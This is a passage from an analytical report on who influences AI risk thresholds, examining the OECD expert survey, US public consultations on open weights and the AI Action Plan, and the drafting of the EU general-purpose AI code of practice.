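The experts rejected company control more firmly than anything else in the survey. They also strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54, the second-highest score) and that companies may play down risks to stay within them (1.44). Yet the stakeholder panel they preferred would include AI companies, and they rated companies' input higher than the public's. These answers are compatible if companies supply information and others decide, but the experts were not asked who on a panel should have the final say.

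Respondents gave the public the lowest score of any source of input, though the score was still positive. The respondents were themselves experts, including academics, officials and campaigners, who may have good reasons to value expert input but may also be biased towards it. Some worried that ordinary people, including those most at risk, often lack the technical knowledge to contribute much. Such knowledge matters much less for deciding how much risk to accept than for estimating the risk.

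The experts wanted firm limits but were unsure about applying them mechanically. On average, they agreed that systems above some level of risk should be considered unacceptable (1.25) and that thresholds should be enforceable (1.46). But the average was 0.00 for a strict rule, such as banning the release of any system that exceeds a risk threshold, mainly because they did not trust current estimates of risk. An average of zero can mean that everyone was neutral or that support and opposition cancelled out.

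The survey may also have made thresholds look more popular than they were. It had no question on whether thresholds were a good idea, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that 98 statements about how to design them may have implied that they were. Four respondents complained that the fixed answers did not suit people who disagreed with the survey's assumptions.

### Where the private sector differed

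Schuett and colleagues compared private-sector respondents with everyone else and reported five large gaps:

| Statement | Private sector | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Use compute thresholds to identify systems that need closer scrutiny | −0.167 | 0.788 |
| Have separate thresholds for open models, whose weights anyone can download | −0.417 | 0.515 |
| Notify an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold | 0.5 | 1.333 |
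| The limitations of current model tests make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate | 0.667 | 1.455 |
| Base capability thresholds on risk thresholds | −0.083 | 0.697 |

These gaps are mostly what one would expect given companies' interests. Private-sector respondents were less supportive of a filter that outsiders can check and of reporting to a public body, and they had more confidence in the tests that developers largely run themselves. On the last statement, they were neutral about deriving capability thresholds from an agreed level of risk, a step that would require someone to state how much risk is acceptable.

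Expertise is another possible explanation besides self-interest, since people who run model tests may know better than others what the tests can do. Most of the consultation's participants criticized compute as an imperfect measure of risk. Heim and Koessler make the same criticism, although they consider compute the best filter currently available.

Each private-sector average in the table is a whole number divided by 12 (−0.167 is −2/12, for example), and each average for the others is a whole number divided by 33, so the table seems to compare 12 people from the private sector with 33 from elsewhere. That is far fewer than finished the survey, and Schuett and colleagues do not give the group sizes or explain why the rest are missing. In a group of 12, one person switching from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" would raise the average by a third of a point.

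The result on compute also contains a misprint. The difference between the groups is −0.955, but the paper prints its confidence interval, the range within which the true difference plausibly lies, as −0.148 to −0.43, which does not contain −0.955. The first figure should almost certainly be −1.48, which would put −0.955 exactly in the middle of the interval.

The corrected interval is well away from zero, so the groups probably did differ on compute. But there are 98 statements to compare, and if the paper uses ordinary 95% intervals, about five would exclude zero by chance even if the two groups held identical views. The five differences in the table are large enough that chance is unlikely to explain them all, but their exact sizes mean little.

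"Private sector" also covers more than developers. The named respondents include people at the accounting firm PwC and at small AI consultancies, who may have no model of their own to protect. A survey of developers alone could have produced wider or narrower gaps.

Even so, inviting different people could have changed the main findings. The average rating for using compute as a filter for closer scrutiny was 0.68 across all who rated it, which Schuett and colleagues describe as agreement from some participants. If the OECD had invited mostly companies and they had answered as these 12 did, it would have reported mild opposition. With so few private-sector respondents and so few businesses visible in the consultation, there is little sign that developers dominated either exercise. The risk was that policy specialists' views would be mistaken for the public's.

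### What the OECD did with the answers

The organisers presented early results to the expert group on 14 November 2024. According to the OECD's (2025) meeting summary, the survey and consultation aimed to assess "expert and public views", although 45 self-selected participants could not show what the public thought. Members of the group questioned whether thresholds were always the right tool, suggesting that they work well where danger rises sharply beyond some point, as with speed limits for cars, but may not suit other risks. Some also pointed out that deciding how much risk to tolerate is separate from measuring it, and the organisers had not asked participants in either exercise how much risk they would tolerate.

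The group then discussed three proposals for its work in 2025, which covered red lines in high-risk industries, AI agents, and safe design. None directly continued the work on thresholds. Members preferred to write scenarios of how AI might develop and affect particular sectors, and the OECD later published a set of scenarios in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026).

Karine Perset, who headed the OECD's AI division, presented the survey on thresholds in Paris on 7 February 2025, at a session the OECD held with Britain's AI Safety Institute. Developers were much more visible there than in the consultation. Of the nine panellists the OECD lists, one worked for Google DeepMind, one for Meta and one for the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. The others came from governments, the nuclear and aviation fields, and organisations that assess AI. The forum set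 out its own position that month in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), which calls thresholds an essential part of the safety frameworks that developers write for themselves.

In an OECD post about the session, the organisers reported that participants wanted governments, developers, civil society, academics and the public to be continuously involved in setting thresholds. They said it was still an open question how to measure each kind of threshold and what should happen when a model crosses one.

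Schuett and colleagues published the full results on 29 August 2025, almost eleven months after the consultation closed, in a white paper from Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative. By then the EU had published its code of practice for general-purpose AI. The paper describes its findings as "suggestive rather than authoritative". It recommends no particular threshold but calls for more work on how to form stakeholder panels and handle conflicts of interest.

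The OECD does not appear to have proposed a threshold of its own since the consultation, so it is impossible to judge whose answers had influence by whether they raised or lowered one. The replies may have affected how officials elsewhere think about thresholds, but nobody has traced such an effect.

The OECD has put more visible effort into the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a voluntary scheme in which AI companies and other organisations describe how they manage risk. The scheme is based on a code of conduct from the G7 group of rich countries. It began in February 2025 and produced 25 reports in its first round. The OECD launched a second version on 28 May 2026 to attract more organisations, especially small and medium-sized ones (OECD, 2026). According to the OECD, the main projects that ministers discussed for its AI partnership include wider use of the scheme, research on AI agents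 and better tracking of national policies. The reports can help outsiders compare how developers manage risk, but a developer can complete one without the public having any say in how much risk is acceptable.

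## Who answers national consultations on AI, and does policy follow?

National consultations on AI have drawn more replies than the OECD's, and in the United States most of those replies came from individuals. Policies that those individuals changed are harder to find. Governments usually acknowledge the comments but rarely name a decision that followed from one. The US government received more than 10,000 responses on its 2025 AI Action Plan, and the final plan was much closer to what companies had asked for than to what most individuals had.

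### Three consultations compared

*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares consultations that three governments held in 2023 and 2024. The US government asked about the risks and benefits of letting anyone download the weights of powerful models. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model responds, and a developer that publishes them cannot take them back. Australia asked about responsible AI in general, and Colombia about a draft roadmap for adopting AI ethically.

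| Respondents | United States | Australia | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 241 (74%) | 161 (36%) | 1 (1%) |
| Firms | 30 (9%) | 106 (24%) | 18 (25%) |
| Trade associations | 9 (3%) | 30 (7%) | Not counted separately |
| Universities and think tanks | 25 (8%) | 66 (15%) | 42 (58%) |
| Non-profits | 17 (5%) | 65 (15%) | 3 (4%) |
| Government bodies | 0 | 5 (1%) | 8 (11%) |
| Other | 4 (1%) | 14 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
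| Total | 326 | 447 | 73 |

Australia received 510 submissions and published 447. The other 63 were confidential, so officials could draw on evidence that nobody outside the government could check.

The American and Australian consultations look very different because of how many private citizens commented in each. When their comments are excluded, firms and trade associations account for similar shares of the remainder, 46% in the United States and 48% in Australia.

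Colombia seems to have heard from almost no private citizens, but this is partly because its form asked people which sector they worked in, so a lecturer who replied in a personal capacity would probably count as academia. The American figures, by contrast, count self-described artists, teachers and systems engineers as individuals.

A trade association also counts as one respondent, however many companies it represents. SIIA's *Response to NTIA's Request for Comment* (2024) is one comment in the American total, but the software industry association has roughly 375 member companies, which is more than the total number of comments.

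Australia has the smallest population of the three countries but received the most submissions, about 19 per million people, compared with about one per million in the United States and Colombia. It left the consultation open for two months and held 12 events for 549 people, but did not publish who attended. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that the Robodebt scandal may also have increased participation. During the consultation, a royal commission reported on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money back from welfare recipients.

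Colombia allowed just over a week for responses. Its science ministry announced the consultation on social media five days before the deadline without attaching the draft roadmap, and one respondent complained that the draft was hard to find. The American consultation was open for about five weeks but had 52 questions, and most respondents answered only one or two. The official in charge had publicised it mainly in speeches at Washington policy organisations.

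### What the three governments did with the answers

Australia gave the fullest reply, an interim response in January 2024 that summarised the submissions and linked some of them to planned measures. Several respondents had called for specialised oversight, and the government set up a temporary expert group, which advised on safeguards until September 2024. The interim response also took up suggestions from the software company Salesforce, the Insurance Council of Australia and an anonymous individual.

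Aaronson and Moreno nevertheless conclude that none of the three governments, including Australia's, was responsive. This seems harsh, since they also say the submissions led Australia to create the expert group. Still, a temporary advisory group is a small concession, and the government might have wanted one anyway.

Colombia published its final roadmap six days after the consultation closed. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that its technical team had carefully analysed the comments and included the relevant ones. Aaronson and Moreno found that the final version kept the draft's structure and content and did not mark any changes. The ministry had time to read the 73 replies in six days, but not to rethink a national strategy. It had probably settled the main points with the academics and industry leaders it consulted before releasing the draft.

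The American case is more disputed. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency in charge, said in the Federal Register that it would use the responses for a report to the president. In July 2024 it advised the government not to restrict open weights for now, but to watch for evidence that restrictions were needed. Aaronson (2025), in *Talking to a Brick Wall*, complains that the agency's report barely referred to the comments. She arranged to interview the staff about this, but the agency cancelled.

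Her criticism is too strong. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) attributes its findings "in large part" to the comments and other outreach, and its endnotes quote many comments by name. One endnote, on how to assess the risks of open models, quotes 17 comments from companies such as Meta and Microsoft, the US Chamber of Commerce, civil society groups such as Public Knowledge, and academics. None of the 17 came from a member of the public writing alone, although individuals sent nearly three-quarters of all the comments NTIA received.

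The quotations do not prove that the organisations influenced the agency. All 17 comments discussed marginal risk, meaning the extra danger from open models. But Alan Davidson, who ran the agency, said in a speech on 21 March 2024 that it had already learned the importance of marginal risk. Databricks, a software company and one of the 17, dated its comment six days later, on 27 March, the last day of the consultation. The agency may have learned the idea from earlier comments, or it may have held the view from the start and quoted people who agreed.

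The advice matched the views of most individuals who commented, and many of the firms, in favouring open models, but it may not have matched the views of the public. Aaronson cites a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,128 people, in which 23% supported open-sourcing powerful AI models, 47% opposed it and 30% didn't know. The question mentioned the fear that open models could help people build biological weapons, so different wording might have produced a different result. Still, it is unsurprising that commenters were more favourable than the public, since people who work with open models have more reason to comment than people with a vague worry about them.

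### Who would set NTIA's thresholds

NTIA also recommended thresholds. For each risk, the government would choose indicators to monitor, set a level at which to consider acting, and list possible responses. An appendix gives the example of a model that helps people make weapons, for which the indicators are how much education the user needs and how easily they can get the materials.

| What it takes to make the weapon | Response in NTIA's example |
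|---|---|
| A specialised master's degree, and materials with no legal restrictions | Consider restricting some models or the materials |
| A specialised doctorate, and materials with no legal restrictions | Consider restricting the materials |
| A specialised doctorate, and lightly regulated materials | Do nothing |

NTIA presents the grid and its thresholds only as an illustration. But anyone filling in a real grid would have to decide how many potential attackers the country should tolerate before it restricts a useful technology. NTIA would leave this work to subject-matter experts and wants them to consider technical capabilities, the law, the effects on society and the benefits of open models. It does not list the public's risk tolerance as a consideration.

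It also recommends intervening only when marginal risks "substantially outweigh" marginal benefits, which favours release in close cases. A more cautious person might ask developers to show that the benefits outweigh the risks.

### Whether companies supply more evidence

Companies might have more influence than other commenters because they give officials more information. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner describes a form of this called information capture, in which well-resourced participants gain an advantage by submitting large volumes of technical material. Tran and colleagues looked for signs of information capture in public comments on AI.

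Researchers searched for US government notices about AI and found 208. They kept 40, from ten agencies, that were strongly related to AI and had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. These had drawn 13,698 comments. They then removed 10,452 comments that were shorter than two pages, because earlier work suggested that short comments rarely contain much substance. Individuals had written 8,327 of the removed comments, and most of the rest were form letters.

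The team also removed longer comments that were copies or near-copies of others. In one pair, both writers introduced themselves as "an everyday American" and made the same complaint about AI companies using creative work, but one was an artist and the other owned a small animation business. These and other exclusions left 2,664 comments. Businesses sent 709 of them, more than any other group but only 27% of the total, with trade associations counted separately.

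This selection is reasonable for a study of evidence, but it removes most of the individuals, who were the majority of commenters. Business is the largest group only among the longer comments that remain.

The researchers used language models to find each source that a comment cited. They then compared the groups, adjusting for the length of the comments:

| Type of commenter | Citations at equal length, relative to business |
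|---|---|
| University | 2.40 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 |
| Government body | 2.15 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 |
| Business | 1.00 |
| Individual | 0.62 |

A business comment of typical length had about four citations, while a civil society or university comment of the same length had between nine and ten. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual firms, so companies may be leaving legal arguments to their trade associations.

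These results make it less likely that industry wins by supplying more research in its public comments. However, they compare comments of equal length, which leaves out the volume that concerned Wagner. In the researchers' model, doubling the length of a comment multiplies its citations by about 2.4, so a company that wrote twice as much as a charity would cite slightly more sources. In total, businesses cited 748 research works, compared with 1,302 for civil society organisations and 1,146 for universities. These totals suggest that companies did not make up the difference by writing more, at least for research.

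Tran and colleagues had also expected businesses to rely more on their own material than other commenters did, as researchers had found with food companies in public health. About half of the business comments cited the company's own material, but this share was not reliably different from that of other groups. Across all groups, 38 commenters accounted for 55% of self-citations, including 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses and nine universities. Of the research that businesses cited from their own organisations, 64% had not been peer reviewed, compared with 49% for civil society organisations and 38% for universities. Publishing before peer review is common in AI, even among independent researchers, and doesn't mean that the work was wrong.

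Tran and colleagues call civil society organisations "honest brokers", meaning participants who widen the range of options before officials, because of the number and variety of sources these organisations cite. They call businesses advocates because businesses cite less and rely more on their own experience. Both labels go beyond the evidence, because the researchers did not record which policies the comments supported. A campaign group can cite research papers, court cases and news reports that all favour the same policy.

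The study cannot show whose comments had influence. Many of the consultations never led to a regulation, so the researchers had no outcome to compare with the comments. They also did not examine how commenters used each source or whether officials paid attention to it. Even a record of which sources officials quoted would not show influence, since agencies in other fields often cite comments without changing the rule. Such a record would also leave out whatever developers shared in private.

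### Who responded on the AI Action Plan

From 6 February to 15 March 2025, the White House asked the public what should go into a national AI Action Plan. The government had already chosen the plan's aims, which were to sustain American "dominance" in AI and to prevent burdensome requirements from holding back private companies. NITRD, a federal research office, published 10,068 responses on its page *Comments Received in Response to*, after officials removed duplicates and off-topic submissions.

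The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counted about 755 responses from companies, non-profits, state and local governments, professional bodies and academics. Individuals sent the remaining 9,300 or so, about 92% of the total.

In a Harvard study, *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) used a language model to sort the same responses. They counted 16 from "Big Tech", 249 from "Small Tech" and 9,318 from "Civil Society", and discarded another 485 as unserious, off-topic or too vague. The civil society category includes private individuals, governments, all trade associations and large companies outside the technology industry. The US Chamber of Commerce, JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo are all in it. The 35-to-one ratio of civil society to technology responses therefore does not show that charities and campaign groups outnumbered technology companies by that much.

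The Harvard total of 9,318 happens to be almost the same as the number of individuals implied by the IAPP's count, but it includes several hundred organisations and leaves out the discarded responses, many of which probably came from individuals.

Carvão and colleagues call the responses a "representative snapshot" of American opinion, which they cannot be, because people chose whether to respond. The researchers also discarded some opinions that matter for setting a threshold. For example, they dropped a comment that AI "has no place in the future of America" because it offered no constructive or actionable input, even though it clearly shows that the commenter would accept no risk from AI.

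The researchers kept 463 other responses that gave little policy detail and were deeply sceptical of AI. Many described training models on creative work as theft, and some called for a halt to AI development.

Individuals had raised similar concerns in an earlier NTIA consultation, on holding AI developers accountable. *The need for trust*, an analysis by the AI company Imbue, found that about 1,200 comments from individuals were overwhelmingly negative. These commenters raised jobs and copyright much more often than discrimination or AI systems that people cannot control. Imbue also found that companies generally wanted to regulate themselves, while non-profits and academics wanted enforceable legal standards.

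An official setting a threshold for catastrophic harm could read thousands of these comments and learn little about how much risk people would accept. Someone who writes about losing work to an image generator may be very worried about biological weapons or not worried at all. But the comments suggest that many people would set thresholds for different harms, and a consultation limited to catastrophic risks would miss that.

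### How the plan compares with the requests

The White House published the plan on 23 July 2025. It is an advisory document without the force of law, though the president signed three executive orders alongside it to carry out parts of it. The IAPP compared the plan with what organisations had requested, and Carvão and colleagues described the main companies' positions:

| Request | Who made it | What the plan contains |
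|---|---|---|
| AI education and retraining | Many organisations, including Amazon, Google and Carnegie Mellon University | Investment in both |
| More data centres and energy | Many organisations, including Amazon and Microsoft | Support, with faster permits and fewer environmental rules |
| Federal law to override state AI laws | OpenAI, Google, Meta and venture capital firms | Advice to agencies to limit some funding for states with restrictive AI rules |
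| Protection for copyright holders | Nearly all individuals and many organisations | Nothing |
| A national privacy law | Many organisations | Nothing |
| Safeguards for high-risk uses | Many organisations | No specific safeguards |

Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Voice Counts*, reached a similar conclusion by another method, using software to identify the main topics in the responses and in the plan. Individuals wrote mostly about how AI affects people's lives, while other groups wrote more about developing the technology. The plan mainly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development, and gave less prominence to individuals' concerns.

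This is good evidence that companies got more of what they wanted, but weaker evidence that their comments were the reason. President Trump had ordered the plan two weeks before officials asked for comments, and his order already favoured fast development and light regulation, so companies might have received much the same plan without commenting. Matching topics is also a rough measure, because a company and a government can both write at length about security while wanting opposite policies.

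The plan also contains priorities that few commenters had raised. The IAPP found that only a few organisations had prioritised "woke AI", yet the plan emphasised it heavily, and one of the three executive orders was about it. The plan also went further than the comments did on export controls and the military's role in AI. Officials evidently had their own agenda, which overlapped with the companies' in many places.

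The companies also disagreed with one another. Meta opposed export controls on open model weights, while Anthropic wanted restrictions on some weights and stronger controls on computing hardware. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, argued against safeguards based on "speculative fear". Anthropic proposed requiring developers to test their models for critical national security risks if there was evidence that AI systems posed them. That comes close to a threshold, since evidence of danger would trigger a new duty. The plan supported evaluating AI systems, but the IAPP found no clear guidance in it on risk-based regulation.

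More than 9,000 individuals wrote, and nearly all of them raised the same concern about copyright, but the plan does not mention copyright and officials did not have to explain why. They may have dismissed the letters as a campaign or thought that copyright was a matter for the courts. Trump may also have disagreed with the letters, since he said when he announced the plan that copyright enforcement should not go so far that it inhibits innovation.

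### The Commerce Department's reporting threshold

The clearest American attempt to put a numerical AI threshold into a regulation was the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal to require reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The public had little part in choosing that number. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had set it as an interim threshold until the department wrote its own definition, and the department proposed the same figure almost a year later. A developer or a safety group could still have argued for a different number at that stage.

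There were good technical grounds for debate. NTIA's report on open weights gives an example of a numerical measure quickly becoming outdated. The executive order defined a powerful model partly as one with at least "tens of billions" of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with about eight billion, was too small to qualify, yet it beat an older 70-billion-parameter model on several tests.

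The right threshold also depends on what developers must do once they exceed it. The proposal only required reports, so setting the threshold too low would have created some paperwork for developers. The same mistake in a ban on releases could have kept useful models off the market. A person could therefore reasonably support a low threshold for reporting and a much higher one for a ban.

The department never had to defend its choice in a final rule. Trump revoked Biden's order a little over three months after the comment period ended, and the department does not appear to have finished the regulation. Tran and colleagues studied only consultations that had led to a government response, so their sample would exclude a proposal that officials abandoned without one. Any developer that opposed the reporting requirement got its way because the presidency changed hands, regardless of what it wrote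 in its comment.

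## Who shaped the risk thresholds in the EU's code for general-purpose AI?

The EU's long consultation on AI thresholds did produce a finished text. The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. It obliges developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks specific to these models that could seriously affect health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The Act leaves most of the method to a voluntary code of practice, whose safety chapter has developers decide in advance how much risk they will accept. Developers had more access to the drafters than anyone else and got several of the changes they wanted, though they lost some important arguments. But the drafters had let each developer choose its own limit since the first draft, before anyone could lobby against the text.

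A developer that signs the code gets a ready-made way to comply with the Act, while one that refuses must still comply and has to show that its own methods are good enough.

### How the drafting worked

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees these rules, began with a consultation that closed in September 2024 and received 427 submissions. It then appointed thirteen experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and company governance. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the office chose them partly for their independence, which included having no financial interests in the outcome.

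Some of the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the code had already taken positions on thresholds. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the group on technical safeguards, had answered the OECD's consultation. Markus Anderljung, a vice-chair of the governance group, had written the 2024 paper on risk thresholds with Koessler and Schuett. As drafters, academics and safety researchers had a form of influence that no commenter had.

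About 1,000 participants could give feedback in plenary sessions and workshops, Kroet reported in the Euronews article *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. The first drew 354 submissions and the second 336, so each drew written comments from fewer than half of the participants. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline.

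The timetable favoured organisations with staff to spare. The AI Office published the second draft on 19 December and wanted comments by 15 January, which gave participants less than four weeks over Christmas. The chairs were short of time too. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), they warned that they might not yet have got to the text that was unchanged. Researchers therefore can't assume that the chairs had considered and rejected every suggestion missing from that draft.

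Developers also had their own workshops with the chairs. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a joint investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl, counted 15 US companies on a reported list of invitees, nearly half the total. That suggests just over 30 companies were invited, out of nearly 400 organisations that the AI Office had approved to take part in the drafting. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Other stakeholders did outnumber developers, but they could not attend the workshops.

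### How the threshold provisions changed

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) already had most of the structure of the final chapter. The details changed a good deal:

| Provision | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks that every developer must assess | Six: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation, discrimination | Five: automated AI research becomes part of loss of oversight | Four: discrimination becomes optional | Four: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, manipulation |
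| Risk tiers | At least one "intolerable" tier without safeguards | An "unacceptable" tier for each risk, on a "comparable scale" where possible | Acceptance criteria that the developer sets in advance | Measurable tiers of capability, at least one of which the model has not reached |
| Decision to go ahead | Better safeguards or a cost-benefit analysis can justify it | Developer explains its reasoning | Comparison with the criteria will "inform" it | Only if the developer finds the risks acceptable |
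| Testing by outsiders before release | "Sufficient" independent testing | A separate commitment on external assessment | Required unless the model is "sufficiently safe" | Required, with two exceptions |

Under the final text, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer first identifies the systemic risks from its model. It must include the four in the table and look for others. For each risk, it gathers evidence, tests the model, works out how harm could occur, and estimates how likely and severe that harm would be. It then compares the results with its own risk tiers, leaving a safety margin in case the tests are wrong or safeguards fail. If it finds any risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards or restrict the model, then repeat the assessment.

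The tiers are capability thresholds. A developer may add estimates of risk to them but doesn't have to. It must estimate probability and severity separately, but a word such as "moderate" is enough. A developer can therefore follow the whole procedure without stating the highest probability of catastrophe it would accept.

Under the code, two developers could reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models. Suppose each has a model that gives a trained biologist substantial help with a dangerous pathogen but is little use to a novice. The less cautious developer has set its limit at substantial help to novices, so it releases its model. The more cautious developer has set its limit at substantial help to trained biologists, so it holds its model back until it has better safeguards. Both could comply if they had described and justified their limits beforehand.

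The second draft might have narrowed that gap. Its risk tiers were to follow any guidance from the AI Office, including on what level of risk was unacceptable, and companies were to use a comparable scale where possible. The final provision on risk tiers has no common scale. The office can still issue guidance, which signatories must take into account when they interpret the chapter. It can also question a developer's justification, but it would have to do so without an agreed scale.

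CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers set their own acceptable level of risk, but it sees the requirement to set that level beforehand as a safeguard, because they can't then adjust it to suit a launch. The requirement does constrain providers, but less than CSET suggests. A provider can update its safety framework, the document that contains its limits, as long as it records how and why it did so and sends the new version to the regulator, the AI Office, within five business days. It could therefore relax a limit before a launch without permission, though it would have to explain the change.

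The final text is stricter about release than the first draft in one way. Under the first draft, published in November 2024, a developer that had met its own conditions for stopping could still have gone ahead based on a cost-benefit analysis. The final text has no such exception, though a developer can still consider benefits when it decides what level of risk is acceptable.

The first draft also had developers specify when a release would "have input or require authorisation" from outsiders such as the AI Office. In the final version, they only describe whether and how outside input affects their decisions. This change did not remove a requirement for government approval, because under the first draft a company could have written that it would need none.

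### Earlier releases as a baseline

The final chapter also lets a developer skip the external evaluation for a risk if its new model is no more dangerous than an existing "safe reference model". The new model must score no higher on relevant tests and show no sign of adding materially to that risk.

A model can serve as a reference if it was on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025, the developer knows enough about how it works, and the developer has no reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable. The developer does not have to show that the model ever went through the code's full assessment.

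This saves work on models that add little danger, but it also means that companies' release decisions before July 2025 partly determine which later models need outside testing. Companies made those decisions according to their own risk tolerance at the time, and nobody consulted the public.

The chapter's glossary also gives developers some influence over future standards. It defines "best practice" as whatever providers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce systemic risk. A developer can rely on best practice to argue that a measure is "appropriate", the word the chapter also uses for risk tiers. But the developer's framework as a whole must be "state of the art", which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice. The AI Office could therefore object if every company had settled on the same weak limit.

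### The dispute over discrimination

The strongest evidence that developers changed the code concerns discrimination, for example by a model that helps decide who gets a job or a loan. The first two drafts included large-scale illegal discrimination in the fixed list of risks. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl obtained confidential papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to EU governments. Both companies asked the drafters, in identical wording, to make discrimination an optional risk, and it became optional in the third draft.

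The two competitors used identical wording, so they either coordinated or copied from the same source. The order of events doesn't prove that the companies caused the change, though it is consistent with that, because the chairs also had a legal reason to move discrimination. The Act limits systemic risks to those "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models, and much simpler software can discriminate too, so the chairs could have reached the same conclusion without reading the companies' papers.

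The other side had good legal arguments. The campaign group CDT pointed out in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the Act's definition of systemic risk covers harm to fundamental rights, and that the Act's explanatory text mentions harmful bias and discrimination. Eight current and former members of the European Parliament expressed "great concern" in a letter to the Commission.

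The final text gave these critics part of what they wanted. Discrimination did not return to the fixed list, but developers must now consider risks to non-discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression when they look for other systemic risks. The first draft said only that developers "may" consider privacy. A developer can still conclude that such a risk is not systemic and take it no further.

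According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, said that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and that model providers had obtained "important concessions". The evidence that the parliamentarians influenced the code is of the same kind as the evidence that Google and Microsoft did. In both cases, a group asked for a change and the next version moved in its direction, so anyone who takes this as proof of the companies' influence should accept it as proof of the parliamentarians' influence too.

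Developers also disagreed with one another about the list. In *EU AI Act*, its comments on the first draft, Hugging Face argued that work on the selected risks would leave too few resources for risks with stronger evidence. Hugging Face hosts openly available models and was invited to the provider workshops, but its position on the list was closer to that of the rights groups than to that of Google and Microsoft. It was still objecting to the selection when it commented on the third draft, but it did not prevail. The four risks in the final text include loss of control, for which there is less evidence than for discrimination.

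### What else developers asked for

Two papers in the German parliament's lobbying register show what the industry wanted on other points. Neither one names its author, but both argue from the providers' side. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice* criticises the second draft for going beyond the Act. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* proposes detailed amendments. Comparing them with the later texts gives a mixed picture:

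| Request | Draft it concerned | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Make outside assessment optional | Second and third | Still required, with two exceptions |
| Make harmful manipulation an optional risk | Third | Still on the fixed list |
| Loosen the performance indicators | Second | The third draft had none |
| Drop the separate adequacy assessment for each model | Third | Developers assess their whole framework instead, at least once a year |
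| Drop the reporting of near misses | Third | Near misses count only as part of a report on a serious incident |
| Treat qualifications for testers as optional | Third | The final text calls its list of qualifications "indicative" |

The performance indicators were numerical targets, such as defining an unacceptable tier for 100% of the risks a developer had identified. Without these targets, officials have fewer simple ways to check whether a company has kept its promises. The chairs wrote that they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. The final chapter is also much shorter, with ten commitments, while the third draft had sixteen for the most advanced models. Industry had pressed for a simpler text, but the chairs had also listed simplification among their aims.

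Developers lost most clearly on outside testing. The Act lets a provider choose between internal and external testing, according to *Key Considerations*, and there are few qualified evaluators. The final code nevertheless requires external evaluation, although there were earlier discussions about removing the requirement, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). CSET judges that the safety chapter as a whole goes "far beyond current industry practices".

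The two exceptions are hard to trace to one source. A developer can do without external evaluators if its model is similar to a safe reference model, or if it searches early and can't find anyone qualified. *Key Considerations* had proposed similar conditions, under which outside assessment would only be encouraged. But the third draft, which the paper was criticising, already exempted models that were "sufficiently safe". The chairs also knew about the shortage of evaluators before the paper mentioned it. In November 2024, they had asked how the code should allow for the "current immaturity" of the evaluation industry.

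In one case the chairs did explain why they had made a concession. The first draft required developers to send the AI Office the same safety report that they used for their own decisions. Some respondents objected that this was onerous and warned that company lawyers might start to demand strict approval before staff could research systemic risks. The chairs dropped the rule from the second draft and asked instead for the reasoning behind each decision. They didn't name the respondents, but the objection about company lawyers most likely came from companies.

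This concession may have been sensible, since a rule that discouraged staff from investigating dangers would make the public less safe. But it also left the regulator more dependent on what a company chose to write for it. Because the chairs explained this change, readers can weigh these effects, which they can't do for most of the other changes.

There is no record of who asked for several of the changes to the thresholds. Neither of the two industry papers mentions the comparable scale for risk tiers, which was later removed. Companies had reason to dislike the scale because it would have made it easy to see which of them accepted the most risk. But the drafters may also have found that nobody knew how to build one. In November 2024 they had asked participants whether any standard or consensus on tiers was emerging, and the second draft called for a common scale only "where possible".

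### Complaints about access

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which both campaign against corporate influence, based their investigation on lobbying papers and interviews with insiders. Several of their sources were anonymous. The groups published the investigation in spring 2025, before the final text existed, so they couldn't cover the points that developers later lost.

By their account, civil society groups attended crowded online sessions in which they could not unmute themselves or post comments. They submitted questions in advance through an app, other participants voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Sources said officials sometimes avoided controversial questions. The office had promised to share minutes of the provider workshops, but the same sources said it did not. It held a workshop for civil society only after the third draft. A participant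 from the rights group Article 19 recalls officials saying then that only minor changes were still possible.

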